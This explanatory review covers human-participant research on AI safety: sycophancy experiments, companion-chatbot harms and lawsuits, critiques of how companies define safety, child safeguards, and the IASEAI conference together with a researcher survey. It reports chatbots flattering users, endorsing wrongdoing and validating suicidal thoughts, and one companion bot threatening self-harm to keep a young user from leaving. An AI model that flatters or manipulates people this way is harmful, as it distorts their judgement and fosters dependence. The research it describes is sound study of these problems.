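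Cheng and colleagues first tested eleven models on a benchmark of 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers had lost the vote, but the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The votes reflect mostly American norms.

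The benchmark could not measure whether this approval changed anyone's mind, so experiments tested its effect on people. In one, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Neither the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, nor whether people were told it came from a human or an AI system made a significant difference to these effects. In the preprint's two experiments, people also rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing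 to use the model again.

These experiments compare two chatbots and include no group without one, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions a few minutes later, not what they eventually did. The comparison is still useful to chatbot designers, who have to choose between these kinds of behaviour.

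Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found related effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants first reported their views on subjects such as gun control and how certain they were (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more confident in them. The chatbots also raised people's opinions of themselves (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Rathje and colleagues warn of "people's preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". This is a problem for one of OpenAI's April 2025 proposals, to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, because people who like flattery and do not recognise it may choose more of it.

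Bo and colleagues mention all four teams as part of a recent increase in research with human participants, which they say is still rare in AI safety and ethics.

### Whether the research changed decisions

The withdrawal of the April update is poor evidence that HCI research influences AI companies, because OpenAI acted on users' reactions and its own monitoring. Later changes are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with that model in August 2025, included a test for sycophancy. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, with lower scores being better. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance, which HCI researchers and psychologists had already studied in people, to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing new models.

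Fang's trial may have contributed to that decision, since OpenAI staff had worked on it, but a lawsuit put more pressure on the company. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. The new tests score what a model writes, so they cannot show whether a month of conversations leaves a user more dependent.

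The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, went further by helping to run the Kirk study, a month-long trial that measured attachment in thousands of people. The institute has therefore treated attachment as worth measuring, as well as testing for dangers such as hacking. However, the trial used an openly available model and was not used to decide whether any company could release a new one.

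California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbots must also remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The reminder to take a break may help with excessive use, but the reminder that the chatbot is not human may do little against flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, knowing that an AI system had written the reply did not make adults less susceptible to flattery.

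Lawsuits put more direct pressure on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots had caused any of the deaths.

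### The warning against company definitions

Some HCI researchers worry about whose idea of safety their field adopts when it joins this work. In *What is Safety?*, a CHI paper, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched for words such as "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", then used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language creates and justifies authority.

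One study found that AI companies described safety as a duty they shared with governments, researchers and users, but left it unclear who would face consequences when a product hurt someone. Google told governments that changes to liability law might place blame unfairly. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies compared their tests to flight tests for aircraft and monitoring at nuclear power stations, although outside regulators can stop operations in those industries.

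Google also discussed how to keep users from trusting an AI system more than "is warranted". De and colleagues treat this as a case of companies extending responsibility to users. Safety engineers would recognise this, since Leveson found in 2017 that operators still took the blame for confusing designs. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and gave this as a reason to release systems gradually and learn from their use. De and colleagues think such statements make failures easier to excuse. Both sides could cite the April update, because releasing it revealed the sycophancy to the company but also exposed users to it.

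De and colleagues warn that participatory methods can lend a company legitimacy if it invites people to comment but keeps the power to set priorities. They do not ask HCI researchers to avoid AI safety, but want them to examine how companies define safety before accepting the definition. They also want conferences to scrutinise their own sponsorship.

De and colleagues' evidence supports a claim about what companies say in public, but it can't show how staff make decisions, because the study includes no internal documents or interviews. Searching for "responsibility" also makes it likely that the results will discuss it. They did not compare the companies with hospitals, regulators or other technology firms, so vague accountability may be common in large organisations generally. One researcher coded the full collection, and De and colleagues say that their readings do not generalise. The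 collection ended in July 2025, before OpenAI published its sycophancy results for GPT-5.

Researchers can also work with a company without adopting its definition. Fang and colleagues had OpenAI co-authors and used the company's product, but they measured loneliness with an established psychological scale and reported unwelcome results about heavy use. Cheng and colleagues took their standard of good advice from people unconnected to AI companies. Kirk and colleagues used a model they could alter without anyone's permission. These are different safeguards against the influence that De and colleagues fear. They are hardest to put in place when a study depends on a company's private data.

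OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so its definition of safety was not the main fault. The company had no test for sycophancy, and no outside body had the power to demand one. OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated its own failure to follow it and chose the remedy. The concern about accountability therefore remains even when a company defines safety well.

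### Safeguards for children and teenagers

Independent researchers have had trouble turning their warnings into protection. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies from 2019 to 2026 on AI and people under 18. Seventy-one of the studies came from CHI. The studies describe, for example, a companion chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a young user tried to leave, and a teenager who deleted Character.AI and then felt guilty about abandoning the characters.

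Of the 52 kinds of safeguard in the studies, 24 were only proposals, one was a design, 14 had been built but not evaluated, and 13 had been built and evaluated. The review's abstract says that few countermeasures had reached implementation, but by this count slightly more than half had. Evaluation was less common than implementation. Saha and colleagues matched each safeguard with the risks it was supposed to reduce, and found that researchers had evaluated only 14 of the 80 pairs.

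Even those evaluations often measured technical accuracy rather than whether children came to less harm. Accuracy can also be misleading. One program for detecting sexual risk, trained on conversations in which adults posed as minors, performed poorly on young people's real private messages. No study tested a safeguard after children had time to find ways around it. Several researchers had suggested ways to limit attachment to companion chatbots, such as natural stopping points in a conversation, but nobody had tested one for long enough to learn whether it worked.

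Saha and colleagues also found no safeguard that changed a model's alignment. HCI researchers instead built protections around existing models. Saha and colleagues conclude that researchers who study children do not try to change the model, and that the people who shape models do not study children. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker, because they searched HCI, responsible-AI and security venues, where alignment researchers seldom publish.

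Saha and colleagues recommend that HCI and alignment researchers work together. HCI researchers could contribute evidence about children's development and help test models for different age groups, while alignment researchers could treat sycophancy in close relationships as a problem for their own field. The recommendations also include collecting young people's preferences for use in training. That would need care, because the adults in the experiments preferred chatbots that flattered them and, at first, chatbots that sought a relationship. If teenagers respond in the same way, training on their ratings of single replies would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with the thumbs-up button.

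## The IASEAI conference and a 2026 survey of researchers

Saha and colleagues' call for HCI and alignment researchers to work together assumes they have somewhere to meet. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held an annual conference for the safety and ethics communities since 2025. In 2026, Bo and colleagues recruited many of its attendees for a survey on how useful they think research with human participants is and what keeps them from doing it.

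### An association for both sides

The association grew out of the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined as an affiliate. Stuart Russell, who had served on the programme committee of the first AIES conference, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit in November 2024. It has since grown to more than 2,000 members.

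IASEAI's leaders come from both sides of the 2023 quarrel. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists a steering committee that includes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Alondra Nelson, who with Lazar had called for a sociotechnical approach to safety. Eric Horvitz, whose 1999 principles came out of HCI, is also a member. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the institute's pause letter, is on the association's community committee.

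The Future of Life Institute also helps fund the association. It announced grants for general support of $1.85 million in February 2025 and another $1.95 million in July 2026. The grant notices describe the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Alignment researchers who work on mathematical proofs will find that goal familiar, but HCI researchers have reason to doubt it because people can misread even a safe answer.

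### Two conferences in Paris

The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa among the speakers. Mitchell and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan also spoke. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* reports that Russell opened by comparing humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

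More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second IASEAI conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. One workshop was about human oversight, which HCI and alignment researchers had mostly studied separately. Its organisers came from DFKI, a German AI research centre, and the universities of Freiburg and Oxford. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* says they asked how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement and what makes it effective.

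The 58 items in the 2026 *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference* cover a very wide range of topics. They include an evaluation of whether advanced models can act stealthily, a draft treaty against building superintelligence too early, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Other papers are close to HCI, such as one on which tasks people would like robots to take over and one on what people need to understand about AI used in mental health support. *Mind the Gap!*, the co-authorship study that left out HCI conferences, appears in the same volume.

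As at AIES in 2018, such a mixture of papers does not mean that their authors worked together.

### The Stanford workshop of 2023

The discussion at a smaller meeting is better documented. On 16 and 17 November 2023, Stanford and the Australian National University brought together researchers on alignment and researchers on fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks and the audience's objections. Harding later co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, which argues for uniting the two fields.

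Dylan Hadfield-Menell used an argument from alignment research to reach a conclusion that responsible-AI researchers had reached in other ways. He and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when a designer cares about several things but can measure only some of them, so the system maximises a score that omits the rest. Under fairly mild assumptions, the system will eventually sacrifice the omitted things to raise the score. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics is the same if the omitted things are what particular people care about.

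Suppose the clinic's supplier has 100 hours a month to improve the chatbot and divides them equally between its English and Spanish versions. It then lets software set the schedule to maximise English speakers' satisfaction. Because that goal gives no weight to Spanish speakers, the software moves all 50 Spanish hours to English, and Spanish speakers lose the help they had before. Anyone who accepts the standard alignment worry about badly chosen goals therefore has a reason to ask who helped choose them.

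Some of the audience doubted that the proof applies to real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another. If clearer English answers also produced clearer Spanish translations, Spanish speakers might gain from work meant for others. This objection weakens the prediction that excluded people will always end up worse off, but they would still benefit only by chance.

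Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented work that used a borrowed method, the focus group. They had asked groups of women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans to discuss a model's answers face to face, and then turned the discussions into rules for the model. These rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. The audience asked whether a leading AI company could make such rules legitimate by running the process itself, especially when researchers still drafted them. The speakers accepted that this was a real concern.

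These exchanges went further than parallel panels because people from one community questioned the other's assumptions and received answers. But Marchal and Gabriel had done their study before they arrived, so they presented a borrowed method at the workshop but did not borrow it because of the workshop. The participants' main conclusion, that a wider coalition should work on AI safety, did not commit anyone to specific action.

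The workshop's participants also noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much work on AI safety. IASEAI has partly addressed this, as CDAC Network's director now chairs its working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them.

### Who answered the survey

Shalaleh Rismani, who had spoken at Stanford about applying safety engineering to machine learning, wrote *Studying People to Study AI* with five others. It was published in August 2026. To find participants, Bo and colleagues contacted IASEAI attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior post. They also recruited through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93 who completed the survey, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical researchers, 25 worked in governance, and 10 were normative researchers, working on philosophy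 and ethical theory. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the respondents.

The sample is better for comparing people already interested in both fields than for describing either field. Seventy-seven of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Only seven worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies that decide when to release a model. Although the 2026 conference drew people from 65 countries, 85 of the 93 worked in North America or Europe.

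Bo and colleagues think the real divide is wider than the one they found, because the researchers most sceptical of human studies were the least likely to take part. That is probably true of technical researchers. But a survey about human studies may also have attracted unusually keen sociotechnical researchers, which would make the divide look wider than it is. All six authors have done human studies and acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped the questions they asked.

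### How much each group values studies of people

Respondents reported how often they did various kinds of research with people, from interviews to controlled experiments, and how much of each kind they wanted to do. Every group wanted to do more of this research than it was doing. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it, and wanted to do more, than technical and governance researchers.

The gap between wish and practice is of limited use as evidence. The first question had answers from "never" to "always" and the second from "definitely not" to "definitely", so subtracting one from the other mixes two scales. Researchers can also express a wish without having to act on it, and they might report the same gap for computer simulations or legal analysis, which the survey did not ask about in this way.

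A more useful comparison came from another set of questions, about four possible harms: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each harm, respondents rated the usefulness of two methods that involved people and two that did not. For biased decisions, the options included studying how an AI system had affected the people it judged and testing the system on standard datasets.

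Bo and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the methods without people from their rating of the methods with people, then modeled how this difference depends on the person's field and on the harm. When the harm was serious and already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with people 0.74 points higher than methods without them on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred methods with people, but by 0.42 points, which is 0.32 points less. If the two groups had the same preference, a gap of at least 0.32 points would arise by chance in about 17 of every 1,000 such surveys (*p* = .017).

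The preference also fell by 0.38 points when a harm was less serious and by 0.33 when it was in the future. Adding the coefficients gives the model's prediction for each harm.

| Harm | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Loss of programming skills (less serious, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
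| Decline of minority languages (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Positive numbers favour methods that involve people. These predictions assume that the difference between the fields is the same for every harm, which may not be true. Technical researchers had almost no preference between methods for studying extinction, which is understandable, since nobody can observe the users of a system that does not exist. But one of the options was to interview teams whose deployed systems had already behaved in worrying ways, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since shown that such teams might have a lot to report.

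The groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the four harms were. The sample is too small for this to prove agreement, but it suggests that researchers at this conference disagree less about which harms matter than about how to study them, which is surprising given the arguments of 2023.

Technical researchers also reported working with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. This points in the same direction as the co-authorship evidence. It does not depend on sorting papers by keyword, but it does rely on the researchers' own estimates.

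### Time, money and advisers

Respondents rated how much obstacles had affected their ability to do human studies, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of money 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these.

The two groups differed on the practical obstacles to human studies. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9 and the difficulty of complying with ethics rules at 1.6, while sociotechnical researchers rated them at 0.87 and 0.67. Both groups gave the same low rating, 1.1, to doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust. Many technical researchers therefore seem to be held back more by not knowing how to run such studies than by doubts about their value. More money would help both groups but would not by itself bring technical researchers level with sociotechnical researchers,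 though training and help with ethics review might.

One interviewee had planned an experiment that used neuroscience to study how people interact with AI. It would have cost about $300,000, but the loss of a major grant ended it. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. By those figures, one human study costs as much as 300 computational papers, but this compares an expensive kind of experiment with a cheap kind of paper. Paying 500 people $5 each to take part in an online experiment would cost $2,500. Training a large model costs far more than $1,000, and the interviewee's estimate for a computational paper probably leaves out the researcher's salary.

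The time that human studies take is harder to reduce. Researchers have to wait for ethics approval, find suitable participants and remove fraudulent ones. One interviewee said studies outside the laboratory can take ten times as long because they depend on partnerships, such as those with hospitals. Companies may also replace the model before the results are ready. Another interviewee described a colleague who was running a large human study and wished he could go back to benchmarks, which produce a good result in a few months.

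Advisers and colleagues can discourage researchers before cost becomes an issue. One student's adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and building AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects that mattered to them while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research" and think she was there only because she was a woman.

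In the survey, though, concerns about careers averaged only 0.93 and concerns about publication 1.0, among the lowest ratings. Such pressure may be severe for a few people and slight for most. The people it affected most may also have already changed subject or left research, in which case they would not have received the survey.

Bo and colleagues suggest that students have a second supervisor from another discipline, that AI safety fellowships include places for human studies, and that funders allow for the higher costs. They also argue that advertising grants as "alignment" discourages researchers from proposing human studies, citing the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as an example. The name may well have that effect, but the institute also helped run the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, one of the largest human studies in this area.

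### Human-washing

If conferences and funders respond by demanding human participants, researchers may include them superficially to make their studies look valid, which Bo and colleagues call "human-washing".

Suppose the clinic's supplier asks 30 healthy employees whether the chatbot's answers are clear, then advertises that it has tested the product with people. None of the employees has chest pain, and nobody watches what they would do after reading the answer, so the test could not have detected the failure that kept the woman at home. Ten careful interviews with heart patients would reveal more, which is why the size of a study is a poor way to recognise human-washing. A better way is to ask whether any result could have changed the researchers' conclusion.

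Some interviewees thought weak studies were already common. A policy manager at a nonprofit called existing trials of how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher said that some human studies use methods that cannot answer their research questions. The warning about human-washing is reasonable, but Bo and colleagues do not count such studies, so nobody knows the scale of the problem. Reviewers who run human studies themselves could catch many of the bad ones.

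### Whether the conference joined the communities

Interviewees liked having a conference for several disciplines, but some thought IASEAI still belonged more to safety than to ethics. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and the Future of Life Institute's $3.8 million in grants is consistent with the claim about money. A sociotechnical researcher found the attempts to bridge the disciplines superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". This researcher thought HCI researchers and social scientists should approach alignment researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

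Two people's impressions are limited evidence about a conference, but they carry some weight because both people had agreed to discuss the subject at length and neither seems to have been hostile to the idea of a joint venue.

IASEAI clearly provides the weakest of the four kinds of evidence of integration, a shared venue. It also provides a little of the next weakest, shared authorship, because one workshop had organisers from several institutions, but nobody seems to have measured how often its authors write with people from the other community. Focus groups and public votes on a model's rules are real cases of borrowed methods, but they had already appeared at Stanford before the association existed. No documented case shows a developer changing or withholding a system because of a finding presented at either of its conferences. On this evidence, the association could still be an example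 of compartmentalised coexistence, though with better-known speakers and a larger budget than most.
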